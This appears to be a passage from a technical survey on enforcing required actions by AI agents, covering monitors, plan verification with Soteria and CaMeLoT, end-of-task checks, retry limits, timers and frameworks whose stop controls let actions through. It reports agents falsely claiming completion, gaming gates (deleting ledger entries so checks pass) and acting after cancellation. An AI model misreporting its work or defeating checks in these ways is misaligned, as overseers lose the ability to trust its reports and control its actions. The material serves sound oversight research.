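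These results mainly show how well Agent-C prevents wrong actions. Under the two benchmark rules that Kamath and colleagues discuss in detail, the agent must identify a customer before opening an order and may send refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. An agent can obey both by doing nothing. In the airline tasks, every run with Agent-C complied with the policy, but fewer than half completed the task.

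### Results that the agent is waiting for

An agent often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, but an action that the monitor holds back has no result. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate this with email. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it and then decide not to send the message, because the recipient replies only if the message has gone out.

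The payment example has the same difficulty if the confirmation must include a transaction number from the bank. The agent waits for the number, while the monitor holds the payment until the agent sends the confirmation. If the monitor supplies a made-up number to keep the agent working, the confirmation will be wrong. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* describes the ability to store events before deciding on them as unrealistic.

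Holding actions back is more practical when the monitor controls everything the actions affect. An agent that edits a copy of a company's files can see and test the results of its edits. The monitor can then apply all the changes to the real files together, or discard them. No such copy exists for a bank transfer or a message to a customer.

### Inserted actions that satisfy the rule but are wrong

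A monitor that performs the notification itself avoids the waiting problem, but it needs access to the mail server and a reliable link between the events in the rule and what the software does. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues explain that rules usually refer to abstract events while a system performs concrete actions, and that developers have to connect the two. If developers record a notification whenever the mail server accepts a message, the obligation counts as met even if the message later bounces.

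The monitor also needs instructions for what to put in the message. Suppose the company's rule requires only that somebody receive a notification about the machine after every isolation. WhyEnf may choose any recipient that satisfies this rule, and its published algorithm fills in 0. The trace then contains a notification about laptop 7 to recipient 0, which satisfies the rule even though nobody has been informed.

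The company can prevent this by including the owner in the isolation event and requiring a notification to them. EnfGuard can also compose text from recorded values. In one example, its alert names a data centre whose servers have restarted too often. A message could just as easily state that laptop 7 lost its connection at 14:00, but it could include the agent's reason for considering the laptop suspicious only if the agent had recorded one.

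An inserted action can create new obligations too. Hublet and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires an event numbered *x* + 1 for every event numbered *x*. A monitor that performs the second event must then perform a third, and so on without end. A company could write such a rule by accident if it required a numbered receipt for every message and counted receipts as messages. EnfGuard checks rules before enforcing them and rejects those that could lead to an endless series of actions.

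The monitor may also duplicate the agent's action. To finish by 14:11, it may have to start sending at 14:10:30, and the agent may send its own message ten seconds later. A second email to the owner of laptop 7 would do little harm, but a second payment to a supplier is harder to undo. The monitor should therefore notify the agent of what it has done, and the safest actions to insert are those that cause no harm if they happen twice.

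Some required actions depend on a judgement that the rule does not contain. For example, an automatic message at 14:10 about the laptop's isolation might warn an owner whom the company is investigating. Similarly, if the agent must decide within an hour whether to reconnect the laptop, the monitor can carry out either option on time but has no basis for choosing. As a simple fallback, the monitor could alert a security officer, who can judge whether to tell the owner about the isolation, provided that somebody is on duty.

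## Checking the whole plan before the first action

At 14:00, a blocking monitor must permit or refuse the isolation of laptop 7 before it can determine whether a message to the owner will follow. The company can reduce this uncertainty by requiring the agent to submit a plan for the whole task before it acts. A checker can then test whether every path through the plan that isolates a machine also notifies its owner before the plan ends.

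Khoury and Hallé describe earlier work that classifies monitors partly by whether they have advance information about the paths a program could take. A binding plan shrinks the set of traces that could occur, which Basin and colleagues write as *U*. But the plan must be complete. Dantas and colleagues note that a check during the run can handle actions the agent improvises but cannot verify actions the agent has not yet generated.

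### A branch without a message

Suppose a manager has approved the isolation of laptop 7 and the agent submits this plan:

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolate laptop 7 | 2 |
| 2 | Look up the owner in the directory | 3 if the directory has an address, otherwise 4 |
| 3 | Notify the owner | End |
| 4 | Open a ticket for the help desk | End |

The path 1–2–3 complies with the notification rule. The path 1–2–4 isolates the laptop and ends without a message.

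A checker could find the faulty path by listing every path, but twenty yes-or-no choices in a row produce more than a million. A faster method is to track whether a notification is pending. The isolation sets the status to "pending", and the notification clears it. If two paths reach the same stage with the same status, the checker needs to follow only one, because the same things can go wrong from there. It therefore examines at most two cases per stage. In this plan, it reaches the end from stage 4 with a notification still pending, so it rejects the plan and returns the path 1–2–4 as a counterexample.

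The agent can repair the plan by looking up the owner first. If the directory has an address, the agent isolates the laptop and sends the message. Otherwise, it hands the case to a security officer. Both paths now pass. The second passes because it never creates an obligation, but it leaves the laptop connected until the officer acts.

The original plan might have worked, since the directory may well contain the address. The checker therefore stops some runs that would have complied, so it is not strictly transparent. But rejecting a plan is less disruptive than refusing an isolation in the middle of a task, because the agent has not acted yet and can submit another plan.

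### How Soteria verifies a plan

*Soteria* represents plans as guarded transition systems, which are graphs of states joined by transitions. Each transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call. A guard is a condition on the data collected so far that determines whether a transition is available. The plan ends either in an accepting state, which means the task is complete, or in a halting state, which means the agent cannot proceed safely.

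A language model writes the plan in a small programming language. Before any tool runs, Soteria uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check three properties:

- every tool call meets the tool's precondition, such as a positive amount for a payment;
- the plan cannot get stuck, because every state is reachable and at least one guard is true wherever the plan has to choose;
- every path complies with all the policy rules.

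Without stage 4, the laptop plan would fail the second check, because it would have no next step if the directory lacked an address.

For the third check, the verifier keeps a numbered log of the calls along each path and tests the rules at every final state, including halting states. The rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it has this form:

∀*c*: write_file. ∃*c*′: read_file. *c* ≺ *c*′ ∧ path(*c*) = path(*c*′)

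The rule requires that for every call *c* that writes a file, a later call *c*′ reads the file at the same path. It sets no deadline for the read, and a single read can satisfy the rule for two earlier writes to the same file. Soteria rejects plans that contain loops, so every execution path ends after finitely many steps, and the verifier can check whether each required read occurred by inspecting the log at the end.

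If a check fails, the planning model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. In one test with airline tasks, the model produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning rounds when it could use prepared sub-plans, and in 38 of 60 when it had to write everything itself. If no plan passes every check, Soteria uses the best partially verified one.

A pre-action check also runs during execution. When it refuses a call, the agent can consult the plan for a permitted alternative.

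### No violations, but few completed tasks

*Soteria* reports tests on 207 tasks with four language models. Of these tasks, 50 are airline tasks and 114 are retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 are from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that involve files, documents and other software. No run with Soteria had a recorded violation of any of the 98 rules.

Completion rates on Toolathlon were much less impressive:

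| Model | Completed without a guardrail | Completed without a guardrail and without a violation | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The range from 9.3% to 18.6% is four to eight completed tasks out of 43. Conformance and completion differ because the rules apply to the agent's calls, while the benchmark score is based on the final result. An agent that reads several files and then gives up breaks no rules but doesn't complete the task.

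The read-back rule is easier to satisfy if the agent writes less. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent wrote files 281 times across the 43 tasks without a guardrail and 62 times with Soteria. The number of reads was similar, at 685 without Soteria and 658 with it. The paper presents these figures as evidence that Soteria verifies its output, but they also mean that the agent had far fewer writes to read back.

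Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 tasks but broke at least one rule in eight of them. With Soteria, it completed eight tasks and broke no rules in any of them. Whether this is a good trade depends on the rules, since some forbid the agent to delete production resources while others only require it to list a directory before writing a file.

The absence of violations is also weaker evidence about required actions than it seems, because only two of the 98 rules require a later action. One requires reading a file back after writing it, and the other requires reading it back after editing it. The remaining 96 require an earlier action or restrict a call's arguments, so a monitor can enforce them by refusing calls. In the airline tasks, verifying the plan reduced violations from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. Violations disappeared only when the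 runtime monitor was also active.

The monitor tests the two read-back rules when the agent finishes the task. The paper limits each run to 100 steps but does not specify how it counts a run that reaches this limit with a required read still not done.

### A ticket that must be resolved or escalated

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds plan verification to CaMeL, an agent design from Google DeepMind that defends against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material. CaMeL splits the work between two language models. One receives the user's trusted request and writes a plan as restricted Python code. The other extracts information from untrusted text and has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the code, calls the tools and checks each call against policies that allow or deny it.

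These policies judge one call at a time, so they cannot naturally express that something must happen later. CaMeLoT's main example is a rule for a team that handles security alerts. If the agent opens an incident ticket, it must resolve the incident or escalate it to the response team before it finishes:

AG(create ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate))

The operator A means "on every path", and G and F have the same meanings as in the notification rule. Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT converts the Python code into a finite-state machine. A program called a model checker then tests the formula against every behaviour of the machine. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which revises the plan.

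In one experiment, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan that opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates a workstation and resolves the incident. They then wrote seven unsafe variants, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, including the one that left the ticket open. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only one, which is unsurprising because the researchers chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL's policies can express. In four further tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote faulty plans in response to requests designed to elicit them. CaMeLoT rejected all four, including one that left a ticket open for the day shift.

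Another of the seven rules requires every plan to isolate the workstation. This rule catches an attack that persuades the agent to do nothing, but it would also reject a plan that correctly closes a false alarm. The accuracy of a check for required actions depends on how well the company has described when those actions are required.

CaMeLoT can also reject a plan because of a path that could never occur. Suppose the plan isolates a laptop if a scan finds malware, and later notifies the owner under the same condition. CaMeLoT treats the two checks as independent, so its state machine includes a path that isolates the laptop without notifying the owner. Soteria keeps track of the conditions along each path, so it should be able to accept this plan. *Agentproof* (2026) acknowledges that its checker for workflow graphs has the same limitation as CaMeLoT. Wrongly rejecting a plan usually leads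 to another round of planning.

Loops cause a similar problem. CaMeLoT lets the state machine repeat a loop or leave it at any point, which keeps the machine finite without fixing the number of repetitions. The standard meaning of AF covers every path, including one that repeats the loop forever. If the notification comes after the loop, the plan therefore fails the check unless the checker assumes that the loop ends. Soteria avoids the problem by rejecting all loops.

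### Mistakes in the rules and the plan

The checker needs formal versions of both the plan and the rule, and translating them from ordinary language can introduce errors. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate written plans and their expected behaviour into formal models. GPT-5 did well on a simplified benchmark, with an F1 score (which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases) of 96.3%, but some verdicts were still wrong.

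Soteria and CaMeLoT don't need to translate the plan because the planning model writes it as code from the start, but the rules still need translation. For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and the researchers checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. When the researchers later audited the results, they still found rules that were missing or incorrectly encoded.

CaMeLoT can also derive required actions from the user's request. To limit errors, it has the language model choose from a fixed set of obligation types and uses ordinary software to convert the choice into a formula. This method identified exactly the right state-changing tools for 85 of 97 tasks from AgentDojo. The obligation types include "*a* requires eventual *b*", but none has a time limit.

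### When the run differs from the plan

Even a correct plan does not guarantee the notification if the agent can depart from it. In its normal mode, Soteria shows the agent a flowchart of the remaining steps, but the agent chooses its own calls. It could isolate laptop 7 and then return a final answer without sending the notification that every path in the plan includes.

Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and permits only the calls available at the current stage. After the isolation, the agent can therefore only notify the owner. If the model stops making calls before the plan ends, the software prompts it to continue, but the model may still fail to propose the notification.

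CaMeL removes this possibility because the interpreter executes the plan itself. After isolating the laptop, it moves on to the notification without calling the planning model to choose the next step. In terms of the impossibility argument, the system can now both identify the required action in advance and perform it.

The interpreter can still block the notification. Nikolaou and colleagues note that an accepted plan may fail one of CaMeL's policies during the run, because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, are unavailable beforehand. If the notification quotes a log that the owner is not allowed to see, the interpreter could isolate the laptop and then block the notification.

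Soteria's proof assumes that every tool behaves as its contract specifies. If a tool returns a result that contradicts its contract, Soteria aborts the run, which could leave a laptop isolated and its owner uninformed. If a call fails because of a network timeout, the model can try again from the same stage, so a run can repeat the same call many times even when the plan has no loops.

CaMeLoT does not model what tools do. Its approval rule, for instance, only requires the plan to request approval before an isolation, even if the request is denied. A notification rule written the same way would accept a plan that calls the mail tool, even if the mail server later rejects the message.

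If a company instead requires successful delivery and treats failure as a possible result of every attempt, no plan with a limited number of attempts will pass, because they could all fail. The company has to assume that the mail server works or accept another outcome when it doesn't, much as the ticket rule accepts escalation when the agent cannot resolve the incident.

### Adding up the minutes

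A plan can put the notification after the isolation without ensuring that the owner receives it within ten minutes. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), a formal theory of agent workflows, makes the related point that banning procedures that call themselves prevents endless recursion, but bounding the whole workflow also requires limits on loops, external calls and waits.

With such limits, the company can calculate the longest possible delay. If step *i* takes at most *d*ᵢ seconds and happens at most *n*ᵢ times, every path from the isolation to the notification must satisfy

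Σ *n*ᵢ*d*ᵢ ≤ *k*

where *k* is the horizon, here 600 seconds. Suppose the plan contains these steps after the isolation:

| Step | Maximum duration | Maximum repetitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the laptop's logs | 150 s | 1 | 150 s |
| Have a language model write the message | 40 s | 1 | 40 s |
| Try to send the message | 30 s | 3 | 90 s |
| Wait before trying again | 60 s | 2 | 120 s |

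The total is 400 seconds, or six minutes and forty seconds, so the plan fits within the horizon. If copying the logs had no maximum duration, the company couldn't calculate a total to compare with the deadline. It could then copy the logs after the notification, so that the copying no longer affects the total.

A loop over several laptops also needs a limit. Suppose the plan skips the logs, isolates every infected laptop first and then notifies the owners one by one. Each notification can take up to 250 seconds. With two laptops, the last owner waits at most 500 seconds after the isolation, but with three the wait could reach 750 seconds. The plan could instead notify each owner before isolating the next laptop. Every owner would then hear within 250 seconds of their laptop's isolation, but the third laptop could stay connected up to 500 seconds longer.

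The time a language model needs is especially hard to bound. In *Soteria*'s airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, the median planning time was about half a second per turn, but one turn in a hundred took about eight seconds or longer. *JOVE* (2026), which assigns language models to the steps of a task, uses a probabilistic target instead of a guaranteed maximum. In its main experiment, a task should finish within 16 seconds with at least 90% probability. Under such a target, as many as one owner in ten could be notified late.

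To guarantee a maximum, the software has to cut off each step when its time runs out. Even then, the sum limits only how long the attempts take. If all three attempts to send the message fail, the plan ends before the deadline, but the owner of laptop 7 still doesn't know that it has been isolated.

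## End-of-task checks

A run can end without the owner of laptop 7 being informed, either because every attempt to send the message failed or because the agent never tried to send it. The company can respond by adding an end-of-task check. If any obligation is still pending when the agent declares that it has finished, the check rejects the declaration and the run continues.

### Refusing the declaration

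The software around the agent keeps a list of pending obligations. Each isolation adds an entry, and a notification about the same machine removes it. When the agent declares itself finished, the software ends the run only if the list is empty. Otherwise it returns the open entries as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues:

| The agent proposes to | Pending before the proposal | Response of the software |
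|---|---|---|
| isolate laptop 7 | Nothing | Permits it and adds an entry |
| read the laptop's logs | Notify the owner of laptop 7 | Permits it |
| finish | Notify the owner of laptop 7 | Refuses it and returns the entry |
| notify the owner | Notify the owner of laptop 7 | Permits it and removes the entry |
| finish | Nothing | Permits it, and the run ends |

This is a pre-action check on one special action. An agent that forgets the notification proposes nothing that a monitor could refuse, but it still has to propose an ending. The check enforces this rule:

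G(finish → no obligation is pending)

Only the agent's declaration can break the rule, and the monitor can block that declaration. A blocking monitor can therefore enforce the rule soundly and transparently under Basin and colleagues' criterion.

The check guarantees that no run ends normally with an unmet obligation. The software allows a normal ending only when the list of obligations is empty, and it removes an obligation from the list only after the required action has happened. The guarantee assumes that the list is correct and that every normal ending passes through the check.

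The second assumption depends on how the agent's software recognises the end of a run. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, a signal from the language model ends the run. The signal may be a phrase in the model's text, a call to a special "finish" tool, or a response with no tool call.

An agent may respond without a tool call because it has finished or because it is asking its operator a question. OpenHands, a system for coding agents, gives a run the status "finished" after any such response, although it has a separate status for agents that are stuck. An end-of-task check triggered by these responses would mistake the agent's question about a missing address for an attempt to finish and refuse it. The company therefore needs to give the agent a separate way to ask for help.

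### A notification in minute 40

The check has no influence on when the agent performs the required action, as this run shows:

| Time | Event | End-of-task check | Ten-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent isolates laptop 7 | Adds an entry | Pending |
| 14:11 | Clock tick | No response | Violated |
| 14:38 | The agent tries to finish | Refuses | Violated |
| 14:40 | The agent notifies the owner | Removes the entry | Violated |
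| 14:41 | The agent tries to finish | Permits | Violated |

The check helped the owner, who would otherwise have received no message. But the message came in minute 40, so the run broke the ten-minute rule. It still passed the check because the check's horizon is, in effect, the end of the task.

Adding timestamps would let the check record that the message was late, but a check that enforced the ten-minute rule would never let a late agent finish. Detecting the problem at 14:11 requires a timer that runs during the task.

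The check doesn't guarantee that the run ends, either, because an agent that never declares itself finished gives it nothing to refuse.

Some runs stop without a declaration. The agent's process may crash at 14:05, or an operator may abandon the task. Frameworks often impose limits too. For example, Vercel's AI SDK stops after 20 steps by default, and OpenHands stops after 500 iterations. None of these endings discharges an obligation. If the software stores the list outside the agent's process, the company can at least find out afterwards which owners are still waiting.

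### The agent's word

To remove an entry, the software needs evidence that the agent has performed the required action. The agent's own statement is the easiest evidence to obtain, and some systems rely on it. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites an agent system that DeepSeek published in August 2026. The system's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves independent evaluation for later.

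Wang, Wang and Wu found that such statements are unreliable. In one example, an agent had to restore a customer's internet connection to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the task done and the software stopped.

The researchers tested this more systematically on the telecom part of τ²-bench. The model had to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program compared the tag with the state of the simulated environment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported the stage correctly in 87% to 89% of cases after completion, but in only 6% to 12% while the work was partly done. GPT-6 Astra was correct in all cases while the work was partly done, but in only 48.1% after completion. Its figures were measured after the researchers had removed a wrapper that made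 its tags unreadable to their program.

With these errors, an end-of-task check would let an agent leave with an obligation open if the agent reported "completed" too early, and would make a finished agent keep working if it reported an earlier stage. Among the five models that did worst on partly finished work, 10% to 18% of the wrong but readable tags claimed completion too early, and the rest named a stage that the agent had already left. GPT-6 Astra's wrong tags after completion all named an earlier stage.

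In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the remaining step and stated that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do. An agent that expects the help desk to write to the owner of laptop 7 could make the same mistake.

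Asking the agent again whether it has finished is little help. When researchers repeated the question to models that had wrongly reported completion, the models again said the task was complete in all 820 answers.

### Reading the environment instead

Wang and colleagues also replayed 336 recorded runs to compare two gates for deciding when to stop. The first relied on the model's markers, stopping a run when the model reported completion or when a required marker was missing. The second ignored the markers and read the state of the environment. The first gate ended 114 runs correctly, and the second ended 164 correctly.

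The difference comes mostly from missing markers. The marker gate stopped 62 runs because the marker was missing and only eight because of a false claim of completion. A gate that tolerated missing markers would probably have done better. Reading the environment removed both kinds of error, but 172 runs still did not end correctly because the agents failed in other ways.

A live test with eight models shows how much depends on what happens after the agent stops too early. Each setting covered 576 runs:

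| What the software uses to decide whether to continue | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The model's marker | 40.8% |
| Whether the model's response contains a tool call | 53.8% |
| The environment, with a basic message to continue | 40.8% |
| The environment, with a message that also permits default values | 81.1% |

The last two settings differ only in the message that sends the model back to work. The more successful message let the model use default values for missing information. Without this permission, 59.0% of the runs stalled, and accurate information about the environment produced no more completed tasks than the markers did. Comparisons between the other settings are less clear because their instructions differed in several ways.

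The refusal for laptop 7 should therefore include instructions for how the agent can proceed, such as whom to contact if the directory has no address. A general permission to use defaults would be risky here because the default recipient could be the wrong person.

### Receipts, outside systems and judges

A tool receipt is better evidence than the agent's own report. The mail tool can return a record that names the recipient and the machine, and the software can add it to the trace. The agent must not be able to write or edit this record.

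Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the thing it judges controls the value it reads. In one of their examples, a test of an installation program used a substitute for the real system that accepted every installation. Many real systems refuse such installations, so the test passed while the program failed. A mail tool left in test mode could mislead an end-of-task check in the same way by returning receipts for messages it never sends.

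A more thorough check could query the outside system, such as the company's mail server, to find out whether the message reached the owner's mailbox or bounced. But the check needs access to the server and may have to wait for the delivery.

Companies also use a language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 airline and retail conversations from τ²-bench. A judge that reviewed the same conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of cases.

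In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, such as cancelling a reservation against company policy. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version. A judge based on a stronger model passed six. When that judge also received the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

Im compared these judges with a much simpler test that uses no model. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. If a required change did not occur, the result is a "missed action", which is an omission. The test caught all 11 forbidden changes, but those cases do not show how well it detects omissions. It also relies on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether the task called for a change, and a company doesn't have such a key.

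Under the laptop rule, that answer needs no key, because a notification must follow any isolation in the trace. An end-of-task check makes Im's comparison separately for each machine and also compares details such as the recipient.

Missing evidence causes the opposite error. Im also tested gates that checked proposed changes against a summary of the evidence. In the conversations Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary left out the order status and the proof of the customer's identity. An end-of-task check based on a summary without the mail receipt would likewise block an agent from finishing after it had sent the message.

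A judge can still be useful for checking what a receipt cannot show, such as whether the message explains the isolation clearly. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge cannot increase wrong acceptances if both the judge and the original check must accept. Anything that passes both has passed the original check, so the only errors the judge can add are wrong refusals, even if its verdicts are poor.

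### A check that the agent cannot reach

*Bounded Loops* builds a whole system around this separation. It gives each task a worker, which may be any agent, an independent gate and a budget. The gate is independent if it meets three conditions:

- the gate and the worker are separate components;
- the gate does not read the worker's account of its work;
- the worker cannot change the gate's code.

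A validation script in a folder the agent can edit fails the third condition, even if someone else wrote it. The system therefore scans the protected files after every attempt and stops the run if the agent has changed any of them.

If the files are intact, the gate checks the result and returns one of three verdicts. "Pass" ends the task as done, and "reject" normally leads to another attempt. "Incapacity" means the gate could not evaluate the result, and this verdict stops the run with an error. The software logs the verdict before the final status.

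Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no task can reach the status "done" without a recorded pass from its gate. The proof follows the program's control flow. Only one line sets that status, that line reads the gate's verdict, and no condition in the procedure uses the agent's claim to have finished. The theorem does not show that the gate's verdict is correct.

Whether a faulty file leads to "reject" or "incapacity" depends on who is responsible for it. The gate rejects an unreadable message that the agent wrote, because the agent can repair it. If the gate's own list of owners is unreadable, the run stops, because nothing the agent is allowed to do can help. The task author declares in advance which files belong to the gate, so the software does not have to infer it.

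### Work aimed at the check

After a check rejects its work, an agent may find a way to pass the check without meeting the requirement behind it. In one task from the *Bounded Loops* catalogue, an agent must repair a financial ledger. The original gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The instructions forbade deletion, but the gate did not check for it. The corrected gate also requires the original transactions to be present.

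A careless laptop check could have the same fault. If it requires a notification time for every machine in a table of isolated machines, the agent could pass by deleting laptop 7 from the table. The list of obligations should therefore come from the recorded isolations, and the agent should not have permission to edit it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for such faults in their own catalogue of 69 tasks, which range from contracts to software. They took work that a gate had accepted, damaged it automatically and tested whether the gate still accepted it. They also asked AI agents, which did not see the gates, to write damaged versions that met the letter of a requirement but defeated its purpose. The two methods uncovered 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. In some cases, a required contract heading remained but the text underneath cancelled the obligation.

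After repairs, the gates accepted none of 171 automatically damaged results. But the same kinds of damage had guided the repairs, so the zero showed only that those tests could reveal no further faults. The researchers therefore froze the gates and tried new kinds of damage that kept a document's structure but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 results (23.3%), including a data-processing agreement with all the required headings and no clauses.

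These figures describe one catalogue and deliberately damaged work, so they do not show how often an agent would find such a gap by itself. Repeated attempts make it more likely, though. If each inadequate attempt has an independent chance α of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 5%, this probability is about 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent. A fixed check will refuse the same message again if it is resent unchanged, but an agent that learns from each refusal may get past the check sooner than the formula suggests.

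### Retry limits

The check can also keep refusing to let the agent finish when refusal does no good. If the mail server is down, the agent cannot send the required notification, so the check keeps refusing. It also refuses if the list wrongly shows a completed notification as pending, and the agent may then send the owner the same message repeatedly. The records behind Zhang and colleagues' action gates sometimes showed other completed steps as pending.

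When Bhardwaj and colleagues first tested agents from four providers, one agent failed every task after the maximum of four attempts. The cause was the researchers' own configuration. The agent lacked permission to write files and did not use the folder that the gate examined, and more refusals would not have solved either problem. When the researchers tested it directly, it created a file in a folder of its own and reported "Created and verified".

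A retry limit ends such loops. The system in *Bounded Loops* stops after at most *m* attempts, where *m* is the limit, if each attempt and each check ends. It can stop earlier if several attempts in a row make no progress. In one test with a limit of ten attempts, or three in a row without progress, a worker that made no progress stopped after three attempts, and one that made progress in its first four stopped after seven.

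Limits need more care when a failed step can send an earlier one back to work. Suppose a notification fails because the agent looked up the wrong address, so the software repeats the lookup. If every step has its own limit on such repairs and each repair restores the attempts of the other steps, two steps can keep restarting each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore use one limit *R* on repair rounds for the whole run. If step *v* may take *m*ᵥ attempts per round, the total is at most

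(*R* + 1) Σ *m*ᵥ

With two repair rounds, three lookup attempts and four notification attempts, the run makes at most 21 attempts. The company can calculate this limit before the run starts.

The system also enforces a spending ceiling, both during and between attempts. It reserves part of the budget so that a run that reaches the ceiling can still leave a written handoff. The system lets a check that has already started run past the time limit, because an interrupted check would give no verdict.

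With a retry limit, a run ends once the attempts run out, even if the agent has not met every obligation. The owner of laptop 7 may still not have been notified. *Bounded Loops* gives these runs the status "halt", which is separate from "done", so every run marked as done has still passed its check. If the software instead accepted the agent's declaration after the third refusal, an agent could finish without notifying anyone by declaring itself finished four times.

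The same choice arises before a run, when *Soteria* reaches its limit on plan repairs and falls back on a partly verified plan. By the end of a run, however, the isolation has already happened. The "halt" status and the list of open obligations identify the owner who is still waiting for a message, but someone or something other than the agent now has to send it.

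## Deadlines, timeouts and fallbacks

An end-of-task check may not find an open notification until after the deadline, so the company also needs a timer that can fire while the agent is still working. Counting down from each isolation is easy, but the company has to decide what the timer should trigger.

| Use of the timer | Example for laptop 7 | Does the owner get a message? |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the agent | At 14:05, the software tells the agent that the notification is still open | Only if the agent then sends it |
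| Stop the run | At 14:10, the software shuts the agent down | No, unless something else sends it |
| Start a fallback | At 14:07, a separate program starts sending a prepared message | Yes, if the timer and the program both work |
| Record a violation | Just after 14:10, the software logs the missed deadline | Only if somebody acts on the record, and then late |

A reminder takes little computation, and the agent has more information about the incident than any prepared message could contain. But a language model receives a reminder only on its next turn. If the agent is waiting for a twelve-minute scan, the reminder has no effect until the deadline has passed. The agent may also ignore the reminder. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, agents declined some steps despite a clear instruction to proceed.

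Stopping the run prevents further actions but does not perform the missing one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity takes days to return. Similarly, laptop 7 stays isolated if the company shuts the agent down at 14:10.

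*AutoSOTA* (2026) describes a system that automates AI research. The system's monitor can instruct an agent to abandon an unpromising repair, and it also ends the run when a time limit passes.

### A clock that runs while the agent is idle

The timer must run independently of the agent's proposals, because a check that runs only when the agent proposes an action cannot detect a missed deadline while the agent is idle. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore includes in its robot control framework a separate component that monitors progress and timeouts during execution. Without this component, according to the paper, governance "degenerates into static pre-checking".

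Many systems detect failed agents through heartbeats, short messages that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) points out that an agent can keep sending heartbeats from one thread while its main loop is blocked. The protocol therefore adds a counter that the agent increases after each model call, tool call or message. If the counter stops rising for a set time while the agent should be working, the server marks the agent as stalled. The server runs the timer, so this check works even when the agent does nothing.

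The obligation needs its own timer in addition to stall detection. An agent that keeps reading log files is making progress, so stall detection won't flag it, even though the owner is still waiting. The protocol also exempts tasks that are waiting for approval, which makes sense for finding faults, but the ten-minute limit still applies even when the agent has a good reason to wait. The company should start the timer when the trace records an isolation and stop it when the mail tool returns a receipt, so that neither depends on the agent's own report.

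The company should also test the timer by letting an obligation expire. When Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own work on agent limits, they found six cases where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it.

### Actions that take effect after a stop

A company that stops an agent at the deadline usually assumes the agent can do nothing more. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this assumption on six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used small programs without a language model, so the results depend only on the framework. Each program started an action, interrupted it with a pause, a cancellation or a timeout, and recorded whether the action still took effect. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure.

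| Framework | Can a parallel action take effect during an approval pause? | Can an action take effect after cancellation? | Can an action take effect after a timeout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No; it refuses to set a timeout on tools it cannot interrupt |
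| CrewAI | Not applicable; people review actions only afterwards | Yes | It reports the timeout only after the action has taken effect |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan used the programming language's standard deadline function. The actions that occurred after cancellation mostly came from tools on separate threads, which the framework could not interrupt. In three of the Python frameworks, tools written to be interruptible stopped cleanly.

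The approval pause, by contrast, fails because the framework suspends only the action that needs approval. If the agent requests another action at the same time, that one goes ahead while a person is still deciding. Khan also ran LangGraph with four language models on three tasks that tended to produce such requests. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. These tasks were not a random sample, and on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench the models usually made consequential changes one at a time. The figure also covers only approval pauses. For timeouts, the tests show that late actions are possible but do not measure how often they occur.

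Newer documentation contains similar warnings. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls of several frameworks and protocols. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the recipient of a cancellation may ignore it.

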